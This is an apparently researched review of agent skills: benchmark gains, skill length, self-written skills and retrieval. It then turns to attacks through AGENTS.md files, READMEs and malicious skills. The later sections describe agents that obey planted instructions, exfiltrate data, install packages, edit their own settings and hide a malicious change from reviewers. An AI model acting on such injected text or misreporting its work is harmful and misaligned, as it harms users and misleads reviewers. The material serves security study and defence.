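SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering, and an automatic check grades every result. Its skills must teach a method for a whole class of problems and may not contain the answer to the task. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them in its list of available skills. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times in each condition. Studies that mention 84 SkillsBench tasks used an earlier version.

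The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the OpenHands harness, and the largest was 25.7 points, for GLM 5.1 in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained more in Claude Code, where its pass rate rose from 43.0% to 61.2%, than in OpenHands, where it rose from 42.1% to 53.1%.

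An agent that already solves most tasks has less room to improve than one that solves few. The *normalised gain* allows for this by giving the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed. If $s_0$ is the pass rate without skills and $s_1$ the pass rate with them, then

$$g = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The average pass rates give

$$g = \frac{0.505 - 0.339}{1 - 0.339} = \frac{0.166}{0.661} \approx 25.1\%.$$

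Li and colleagues report 25.5% because they calculate the normalised gain, $g$, separately for each of the 18 combinations and then average the results. Averaging the pass rates first can give a different figure, as two of the combinations show. The pass rate of GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, a normalised gain of 32.6%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, a gain of 4.9%. The mean of these two gains is 18.8%. Averaging the pass rates first gives 33.75% and 43.7%, a normalised gain of 15.0%, because the weaker model had more unsolved tasks and therefore counts for more.

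The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points), compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know the usual procedures in the last two fields from their training. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 of the 49 skills tested in SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of work in software repositories, did not raise the pass rate.

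*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines why skills help by reading and labelling a sample of about 240 runs. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, the skill mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, such as setting up the environment in the right order or checking the output format. In only 4.5%, it mainly supplied a missing fact.

Thirteen of the 87 SkillsBench tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which occurred on an exam-scheduling task and on a task using Suricata, a network intrusion detector. Each task had 54 runs per condition (three for each of 18 combinations), so a 7.4-point drop is a difference of four runs, and chance could explain many of these losses. The largest gains are far too large to be chance. On a task about replaying a language model's cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% (one run) to 94.4%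 (51 runs).

### Length and wording

SkillsBench tasks with a few short skills gained more than those with many or long ones.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Gain in pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 10.1 |
| Shortest quarter, by length of text | 22 | 19.0 |
| Second-shortest quarter | 22 | 21.5 |
| Longer than the median, except the longest 5% | 38 | 14.5 |
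| Longest 5% | 5 | 0.7 |

These groups contain different tasks, so the table cannot show that shortening a skill would improve it. Tasks with six skills may be harder to help with. The figure for the longest skills is based on five tasks.

A fairer test gives the agent different versions of a skill for the same task. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks as general principles, as detailed checklists, and as moderately detailed procedures with and without one worked example. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash attempted each task five times with each version. Every version raised the pass rate by 18 to 36 percentage points compared with no skill. Checklists scored 0.7 points higher than general principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower with DeepSeek. Adding the worked example raised the pass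 rate by 0.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 with DeepSeek. None of these differences between versions was statistically significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points.

In a follow-up, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether shorter skills save money. They gave GPT-5.4 mini several versions of the skills for 40 tasks and calculated the cost at OpenAI's published prices.

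| Version of the skill | Length in tokens | Pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | $0.0078 |
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | $0.0062 |
| Shortened by a program that keeps original sentences | 3,566 | 44.2% | $0.0066 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | $0.0066 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 under structured headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 |
| Selected parts only | 2,080 | 34.2% | $0.0071 |

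No shortened version of a skill was cheaper to run than the original. With or without a skill, the agent processed about 47,000 tokens per task, most of them from its own conversation history, and OpenAI billed 95% of all input at the lower rate for cached text. Cutting a skill in half therefore removes some of the cheapest tokens in the run.

The rewritten versions also had lower pass rates than the original. The largest drop, 13.3 points for the structured version, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080). Xu and Wu think a model that condenses a skill drops details whose use becomes clear only during the task. The program that kept original sentences did not have this problem, so deleting sentences is a better way to shorten a skill than asking a model to rephrase them.

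A skill can still make an agent use many more tokens or take much longer by giving it more to do. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 182 cases in which a run with a skill passed but took more than twice as many tokens or twice as long as another successful run on the same task. Extra work caused 114 of them, most often repeated tests and checks after the agent had finished the main job. The length of the skill's text caused 43. Instruction files had a similar effect, mostly through extra testing.

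### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for that type of problem without solving it. A new agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Hand-picked skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
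| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse than with no skills. Part of the loss came from the experiment's design. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs examined, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task.

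Other failures came from what the skills contained. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model's skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The hand-picked skill warns against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so the answer would now pass.

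Models write better skills from successful attempts than from failed ones. Jiang and colleagues had Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex attempt tasks repeatedly, then condensed five logs of each task into a skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 59.4% of tasks without a skill, 75.5% with a skill made from five successes and 51.6% with one made from five failures. With cleaned-up logs of the successes instead of a skill, it solved 44.5%. The agent was tested on the same tasks the logs came from, so a skill could contain much of the solution, and the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks.

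### Searching a large collection

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already installed, and Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that these skills also fit the tasks unusually well. For example, one task asks for the days on which certain rivers flooded, and its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Li and colleagues check that the skills contain no task-specific answers, but a skill can pass that check and still suit the task far better than anything a user would find.

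Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the 84 tasks harder in stages. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Qwen3.5-397B in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, loaded only if the agent chose to | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The right skills mixed with unhelpful ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
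| Five skills it found itself, with the right ones in the collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills it found itself, without the right ones in the collection | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Skills raised Claude's score by 15.8 points in the standard SkillsBench setting but by only 3.0 in the hardest one. In the hardest setting, Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower with skills than without them.

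Much of the loss occurred before the agent read any instructions. With only the right skills installed, Claude loaded all of them in 49% of runs, and adding unhelpful skills cut this to 31%. The best search method returned about two thirds of the right skills in its first five results. In the hardest setting, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs, so its small gain is weak evidence of what those skills would have done if it had used them.

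Newer models may have less trouble finding the right skill. Han and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 seldom missed it, and Li and colleagues say that finding the skill is usually not what limits agents in SkillsBench. Neither result involved a search through tens of thousands of skills.

Results conflict for collections of intermediate size. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Song and Wei in which expanding a library to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points on average, mostly because the model chose a wrong skill or none. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the pass rate stayed about the same, partly because a related skill could also help.

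Some of the lost performance can be recovered. Liu and colleagues had the agent try the task, judge which of the skills it had found were useful, and combine those into a new skill before starting again. When the collection contained the right skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them it made no real difference (38.4% and 37.9%), so the second attempt alone does not explain the gain. The agent has to work through every task an extra time.

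### Choosing a skill from a marketplace

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose the skills themselves, so the agent didn't have to search for them. From 37,596 skills on two public sites, they picked the five that looked most relevant to each of 23 tasks, gave the agent one at a time, and told it to use the skill. The table compares the top-ranked marketplace skill with the one SkillsBench supplies.

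| Model and harness | No skill | Top-ranked marketplace skill | SkillsBench skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 18.8% |

Marketplace skills helped two of the three agents, although less than the SkillsBench skills did. This result is better than the one from Liu and colleagues' hardest setting, probably because here a stronger process chose the skill and the agent was told to use it.

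In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and agent, the agent passed more often with a lower-ranked skill than with the one ranked most relevant. For example, one task asked the agent to clean up medical laboratory data with mixed units. The top-ranked skill could convert between units only if the user already knew which unit each value was in, and working that out was a large part of the task. The second-ranked skill had reference ranges for spotting values in the wrong unit.

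Cheng and colleagues therefore broke each task into single operations and ranked the skills by how many of those operations each one supported. The skills that now ranked first had pass rates 4.35 points higher than the earlier first choices with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and 5.80 points higher with Qwen. Each pass rate comes from 69 runs, so the gains are three extra passes with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and four with Qwen. They also developed the method on the same tasks they used to test it. Checking a skill against the steps of a job is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for this scoring system.

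In a separate part of the study, Cheng and colleagues ran all 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. The SkillsBench skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations. But on 32 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each condition had three runs, but they show that a good result with one agent only roughly predicts the result with another.

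On tasks that come with several skills, agents also benefit from a plan for using them together. For 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues wrote out which skill to use at each point and which file it should pass to the next. Compared with a general request to use the skills, this raised the pass rate by 6.5 points with GPT-5.5 and Qwen and by 11.4 points with DeepSeek. The gain was largest on tasks with five or six skills. In a task on reading receipts, for example, the agent had to save the scanned text and then the extracted fields as separate files, so when a field looked wrong it could go back to the text and correct the final spreadsheet.

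None of these studies varies the model, the harness, the way an agent gets its skills and its memory of earlier sessions all at once. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in November, sets out a plan to do so. Eleven current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, will run in four harnesses with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a library from which the agent must choose. The difference between the last two will measure how much of the benefit agents lose by having to choose. Each condition will run with and without memory, because an agent that remembers how it solved a similar task may not need the skill. The plan requires 3,168 runs, and the team has not yet published any results. The runs cover only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology, so even a clear result may not apply to other work.

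### How a skill makes an agent fail

Dong, Gao and colleagues also examined 125 failures that they attribute to a skill. In each, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness failed a task with one skill but passed the same task in another run with a different skill or with none. Only 38 of the 125 cases compare a skill with no skill. The other 87 show that one skill was worse than another, which does not mean the agent would have passed without it. The figures also do not show how often skills cause failures, because the researchers set out to collect failures.

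Irrelevant skills caused only two of the 125 failures. In one, a skill for building applications led the agent to treat work on a software library as outside its scope, so the agent did not create the files the task required. Opening an unrelated skill may waste effort, but nearly all the skills that caused failures in this sample were on the right subject.

**Following the skill instead of the task** was far more common. In 46 cases the agent did something the task required but did it incorrectly, and in 36 it left something out. One task required both the model's parameters and several search settings to be adjustable. The skill's example showed only the search settings, so the agent made only those adjustable. In another 24 cases the agent put its work in the wrong place, often because it followed a project's usual folder layout when the task named a different one.

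A skill can also tie an agent to a procedure that it cannot carry out. The skills for the SkillsBench exam-scheduling task favour integer programming, an exact method of optimisation, although the task allows simpler ones. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three attempts without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the failed attempts, it wrote the problem down incorrectly and then struggled to repair the search. GPT-5.5 solved the task every time with the same skills. In one run its optimisation program stopped, so it switched to a simpler method and checked the result. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks where skills hurt, and suggest that skill authors say when a procedure does not apply and include a simpler fallback.

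**Conflicting guidance** arises when two skills cover the same job. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested seven models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4.1, on 16 pairs of such skills written for the study, for example two sets of rules for commit messages. One rule in each skill contradicted the other skill, but the remaining rules could all be followed together. The models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone. With both skills loaded, this fell to 61% to 62%. Adding a skill for a different job had no effect.

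The models rarely blended the two skills. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and none unique to the other. The main cause was the worked example at the end of each skill, which obeyed only that skill. When both skills ended with an example that obeyed both, the share of these one-sided outputs fell to between 1% and 15%. Telling the models which skill had priority did not bring back the lost rules. Giving them a single file that Claude Opus 5.5 had merged from the two skills did bring them back, and all seven models then followed at least 96% of the rules that could be followed together. The skills were artificial and the models are now old, so current agents may combine skills better.

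In everyday use, a model with two similar skills installed may open only one of them. Yan and colleagues tested 312 pairs of real skills in Claude Code and found that adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated one. The agent completed tasks about as often as before, so a pass rate would not show the change. One project's skill for saving progress notes forbade any change to the Git history. With a near-copy installed beside it, the agent used the copy and committed the work. After such swaps, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of runs.

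Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job, based on the contents of 20,947 public repositories. To address this, they added a hook that blocked the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill. The agent then switched to the intended skill in 96% of cases, usually before it had changed any files.

### When a skill is worth installing

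The most promising skills contain something the model could not easily work out. In the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, where pass rates rose by 67 points on average, the useful skills typically supplied a working script with sensible settings, named the right data source and its oddities, or gave the exact file format that the check required. The comparison script and tax rules in the earlier `billing-review` example are useful for the same reason. A skill with only general advice on careful code review would give a strong model little new information, and its checklist could add work.

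A user choosing between skills should list the steps of the job and check which ones each skill covers, because a matching title is a poor guide. The user should also look for installed skills that do the same job, and remove one or merge them. A merged skill needs a worked example that follows all the combined rules, and someone should check that example because the model will probably copy it.

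Testing a skill is a more reliable way to judge it than reading it. *SkillAudit*, described in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), writes three tasks from a skill's own instructions and has an agent attempt them with and without the skill. In tests of 226 public skills with six combinations of agent and model, stronger models benefited less. SkillsBench found a similar small difference in OpenHands, where skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for its successor, Opus 4.8. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in SkillsBench, gained the least. Because SkillAudit designs its tasks around what the skill adds, a good score shows that the skill works as described. The user still has to judge whether that is useful.

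A team can also test a skill on its own work, as it would a new line in an instruction file, by having the agent repeat a few finished jobs with and without it. The team should check whether the job succeeded, whether the agent opened the skill, and whether it followed the important rules, such as leaving the Git history alone. The jobs are worth rerunning after a change of model or harness, since the new agent may no longer need the skill or may be unable to follow its procedure.

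## Attacks through instruction files

The people who wrote the instruction files and skills described so far wanted the agent to succeed, even where their text made it fail. If an attacker can write to the same files, the agent follows the attacker's instructions just as readily. Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow an instruction file even when all the project's code contradicts it.

### Why attackers want these files

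Planting instructions on a web page gives an attacker little control over an agent. The agent has to visit the page, the page's text arrives in the least trusted role, and that text is gone when the session ends. Providers also warn users about such text. OpenAI, for example, tells Codex users to treat web results as untrusted, even when they come from its own stored copies of pages.

An instruction file avoids all of these obstacles in Codex and Claude Code.

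| Text | Who brings it into the context | Role | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The model, by fetching it | Tool | Until the session ends |
| The project's instruction file | The harness, in every session | User | Every session in that project |
| The user's personal instruction file | The harness, in every session | User | Every session in every project |

An agent can load an instruction file that the user didn't ask for and doesn't know exists. Microsoft's VS Code editor, for example, can include a project's AGENTS.md in its chat automatically. Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* describes a demonstration in which an ordinary-looking AGENTS.md led the agent to email internal data outside the organisation.

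An attacker can get text into an instruction file without access to the victim's account. A contributor can propose a change to the project, and a program that runs inside the project folder can write the file directly. The agent can also write it, if text it has read leads it to.

### How planted text gains authority

Li and colleagues use the term *context privilege escalation* for planted text that ends up with more authority than its origin deserves. Suppose an attacker controls one source of context, $S_j = (s_j, \rho_j, \sigma_j)$, and the agent copies its text, or something close to it, into another source, $S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$. The text $s$ stays roughly the same while its role $\rho$ or its scope $\sigma$ goes up:

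$$\rho_j < \rho_k \quad \text{(message-role escalation)}$$

$$\sigma_j < \sigma_k \quad \text{(cross-scope escalation)}$$

In the earlier example, a soup recipe contained an instruction to end the summary with a poem about cats. While the agent is reading the page, that instruction is a tool result that applies to one session. If the agent saved it in the project's CLAUDE.md, and then in the user's personal file, the triple would change as follows:

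$$(s, \text{tool}, \text{session}) \;\rightarrow\; (s, \text{user}, \text{project}) \;\rightarrow\; (s, \text{user}, \text{user})$$

Moving the instruction from the web page to the project file gives it a higher role and a wider scope, so everyone who works on the project with Claude Code would get poems. Moving it from the project file to the personal file widens only the scope, and one user would get poems in every other project too. Deleting the recipe page would not remove the instruction from either file.

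The design fault is that a harness assigns text its role and scope based on where the text is stored, regardless of who wrote it. Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy can't help once a stranger's text is labeled as coming from the user or the system.

The fault also affects code review. When a maintainer asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change, the harness may load instruction files included in that change. The stranger's text then counts as project instructions during the review, even if the maintainer later rejects the change.

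### What the 12 harnesses have in common

Li and colleagues built a program called CORA to find out how many sources have this weakness. It lists every place a harness takes text from, puts a random marker in each, and checks whether the marker reaches the model and under which role.

CORA listed 463 sources across the 12 harnesses and confirmed 282 of them, 15 to 41 per harness. It set aside 161 because an attacker could not put free text in them, and it failed to build a test for the other 20. The researchers also listed sources by hand for two harnesses, and CORA missed 2 of 30 in Codex and 4 of 42 in Gemini CLI, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

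| Kind of source | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settings files | 97 | 34.4% |
| Skills, MCP servers and other add-ons | 79 | 28.0% |
| Instruction files and the agent's saved notes | 68 | 24.1% |
| Information the harness gathers, such as details of the project | 38 | 13.5% |

Of the 282 confirmed sources, 183 enter the context in the system role, and 74 apply to everything a user does. Users would have trouble guessing this, because vendors seldom document the full list. Text planted in any of these sources would gain authority, but an attacker would first need a way to write to one.

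CORA tested whether text could move from a less trusted source to a more trusted one. It found 1,761 pairs of sources in which the second had a higher role (940), a wider scope (640) or both (181). For each pair, it put an instruction in the less trusted source and ran the agent once to see whether the agent would copy it into the more trusted one. It then deleted the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project.

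With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction was in the new session's context for 1,315 pairs (about three quarters of the total), and the agent obeyed it in 1,034 (59% of the total). GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same result. The instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to the reply, and a model may refuse a damaging request that arrives by the same path. But every test used the same simple template, and Li and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do better. The 59% therefore measures how open the paths are and gives little idea of how often a real attack would succeed.

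Settings files can extend an attack beyond text, because a changed setting can connect the agent to an outside server or add a hook that runs the attacker's command. When users turn off approval prompts, 10 of the 12 harnesses let the agent edit its own settings. Claude Code and Aider still ask the user first.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions that reduce the risk. The researchers also want every vendor to publish a list of the sources its harness loads, with the role and scope of each, similar to the component lists that some software makers publish.

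### A dependency that wrote AGENTS.md

A project's *dependencies*, the outside libraries it uses, run code on the developer's machine or in the agent's workspace. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI security team used a dependency to take control of Codex.

1. The team wrote a malicious library in the Go language and used it in a tiny program that prints a greeting.
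2. A developer asked Codex to change the words of the greeting. Codex began the job in an isolated workspace with no internet access.
3. Building the program ran the library's code, which created an AGENTS.md file in the project.
4. Codex noticed the new file and followed it. It added a five-minute delay to the start of the program and tried to keep the delay out of the description that human reviewers would read.

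The delay was a stand-in for more harmful code. If a reviewer had accepted the change, a request to edit one line of text would have put an attacker's code into the product.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker could already run code before AGENTS.md was involved. Without an agent's help, a malicious library could edit the project's source files or slow the program down, since the library's code is part of the finished product.

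The agent gives the attacker extra reach. A library that edits source code directly needs code that works in any project that installs it, whereas an agent can fit the same change to each project. The change also comes from a tool the developer trusts, in response to their own request, and it stays in the project after the developer removes the library. A reviewer who reads every changed line would catch the delay either way, but one who relies on the agent's description might not. OpenAI is right that the dependency is the bigger problem, but its reply doesn't address the harm done when an agent misreports its work.

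That reply also applies only when the attacker can already run code, and in the next case the attacker needed just a text file.

### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents on its customers' computers. On 22 October 2026, the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the software had stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install the known malicious package `function-color`, before any of its code ran. Company researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

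Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers point out that most browsers save files to Downloads without asking, so a website could have put it there, and they built a demonstration showing that this is possible. If that is what happened, the text gained authority from where it was saved. On a web page it would have been a tool result for one session, but in a folder where someone starts an agent it became the instructions for a project.

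The researchers then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that in more than 90% of attempts, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task the user gave it. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package only once. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would start with every later Codex session, in any folder.

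Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder the user trusts, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once someone has worked there. The planted file was 13 KB, which was also well within Codex's size limit.

The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code and found the agent much harder to fool. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed a setting so that its requests went to a server the researchers controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to act as that user. In about a fifth of the tests, they also ran code on the machine during the same session.

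The two success rates cannot be used to rank the products because they come from different attacks. An unknown attacker wrote the Codex file to install a package, while Forever Security wrote the Claude Code file to steal a token. Both rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

Its figures are also an uncertain guide to how many people are at risk. About half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but those customers are companies, and a company counts even if only one employee does so. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions from that folder on customers' machines. David (2026), a security engineer who reviewed the evidence in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, could not check the usage figures independently.

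It is also unclear what the attack would have done to this customer. David notes that the malware campaign behind the package infects Windows computers, while the planted file relied on a program that comes with macOS. Forever Security still advises people to treat any computer with `function-color` on it as compromised and to replace their login tokens.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research. Both recommend starting agents in the project's own folder. Weizman and Samet argue that the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. But the design could be safer. A harness could require the user's approval before following an instruction file that appeared after the user had trusted the folder. The changes that Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline made after the CORA study show that vendors can alter how a harness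 loads text.

Other attackers have used project files that developers' tools trust. Google Cloud describes a folder, labelled as a coding challenge, containing a settings file that a code editor reads when someone opens the folder. The file could make the computer download and run an attacker's program. Security scanners missed it for several days, and Google's analysts linked it to a group they were already tracking. The attack didn't need a language model, so training a model to resist planted instructions would not have stopped it.

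### Ordinary project text

A README lacks the formal authority of AGENTS.md. It is written for people, the harness does not load it as an instruction file, and the model sees it only as a tool result after opening it. But when a user asks an agent to install a program, the README usually contains the installation steps, so carrying out the request means following the README. The request therefore gives the text authority that a tool result would not otherwise have.

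In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would follow malicious instructions in a README. They added a setup step to 500 READMEs from public projects in five programming languages. The step would send a private file from the user's computer to someone else. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to a terminal, files and the internet, then followed the documentation. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

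The agent leaked the data in up to 85% of cases. The project's language and the position of the planted step made little difference. The agent was much more cautious about emailing a private file than about copying it to a server, although the harm to the user is the same. Its caution seems to have depended on the kind of action rather than on who would receive the data.

Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model, and the study's evidence on others is less direct. In a simulation with four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, between 46% and 79% of runs ended with the model calling a function that would have leaked data. No data could leave the simulation, so these rates measure only how often the models made the call. An agent's surroundings can still prevent a leak. Another agent, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the command to send it, which failed only because the agent's sandbox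 blocked outgoing traffic.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute planted instructions in the documentation and source files of a copy of a popular Python library. When users asked Claude Code or Codex to review the library for security problems, the agent ran the attacker's program. The attack worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others, in modes that let the agent approve routine actions without asking, and it needed no instruction file, skill or MCP server. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes a test by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which Claude Code gave an outsider control of the computer by following a project's setup notes.

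Such text is rare in public projects so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched two million READMEs and found text hidden from human readers in 102,355 of them, or 5.1%. After removing copies and very short passages, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the remaining 127,995. It flagged 1,528 that could steer an agent, and 1,864 projects, about one in 1,070, contained at least one of them. The true share of attacks must be lower, because the model flagged any passage that could influence an agent, whatever its author intended. However, the search covered only hidden text, and a planted setup step can also appear in visible text.

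### Whether anyone notices

Kao and colleagues also tested human readers. They gave 15 people from a European university three altered READMEs each and asked them to point out sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. Nobody identified the planted instruction in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews the reader noticed nothing odd, in 18 the reader commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing, and in the other three the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

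The sample is small. If 18% of such readers would spot the instruction, a group of 15 would still contain nobody who did about one time in 20:

$$(1 - 0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05$$

The researchers deliberately avoided mentioning security, so the result applies to people reading a README in passing. A reviewer looking for an attack would probably do better. Kao and colleagues tried 12 rule-based scanners and 6 language models, and none caught the attacks reliably without raising too many false alarms. Genuine setup guides are also full of commands and file paths, so they can be mistaken for attacks.

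An agent may recognise an attack in an instruction file and still not warn the user. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested how project instruction files affect the security of the code that agents write. In 18 sessions the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but only four of the final replies mentioned the file. Recognising the attack did not by itself protect the code.

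The study found no significant effect on security overall. About one in seven pairs of results differed in security, but the gains and losses cancelled out. With only one attempt at each task, the experiment could not separate a small effect from chance. Under every condition, 80% to 92% of the results appeared to work, so a developer could not have identified the less secure ones by whether they passed tests. The researchers recommend that an agent's final reply name every instruction file that influenced a change, as Claude Code often does, and that developers review edits to these files as carefully as edits to code.

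## Attacks through skills

Unlike the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which took effect without the user choosing it, a malicious skill usually reaches the agent because the user chose to install it, expecting something useful such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. The skill's author can then supply both code and instructions.

### How a skill differs from a software package

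Attackers have long spread malware through npm and PyPI, the public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Snyk, which sells security tools, has seen the same methods in skills, including names that resemble a popular product and publishers who are malicious from the start. Some packages run code during installation, and a skill's setup instructions serve the same purpose.

The main difference between a skill and an ordinary software package is that an agent reads the skill's SKILL.md and follows its instructions, whereas a package manager only copies a package's README to the computer. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare writing a malicious skill to writing a phishing email, because it takes no programming.

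An installed skill also gets every permission of the program that runs it, without the user approving its access to each password or key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *ambient authority*. Code in an ordinary package often has the same access. But an agent may also have access to the user's email, chat accounts and notes from earlier sessions, and a skill's author can use that access just by writing instructions.

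### Four points of entry

Whoever writes a skill's name and description can influence which skill the agent opens. This matters most when two skills do the same job, because an agent may use a near-copy without telling the user, as in the tests by Yan and colleagues. Those skills were harmless, but a user could end up running an attacker's copy in the same way, even when the genuine skill is also available.

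A skill's instructions take effect when the agent opens the skill. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that led the agent to send the attacker a copy of the user's messages without telling the user. The attacker didn't have to break into the mailbox, because the user had already given the agent access to it. The model cannot refuse commands that Claude Code runs while loading a skill.

The scripts are closest to traditional malware. A calculator skill in the same study contained a script that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Another skill, a near-copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

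A skill can have the agent fetch a web page or a program while it works, and whoever controls that address can change its content at any time. Someone who reviews the skill before installing it therefore can't know what the agent will receive later. Downloading and running outside code was the most common technique that Liu and colleagues found.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes skills that lead an agent to write entries in its saved notes or in AGENTS.md. Those entries can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill.

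### The 157 confirmed skills

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills in public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They then narrowed the collection in three steps.

1. A program searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 helping to judge the instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
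2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake keys as bait, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as an unexpected network connection.
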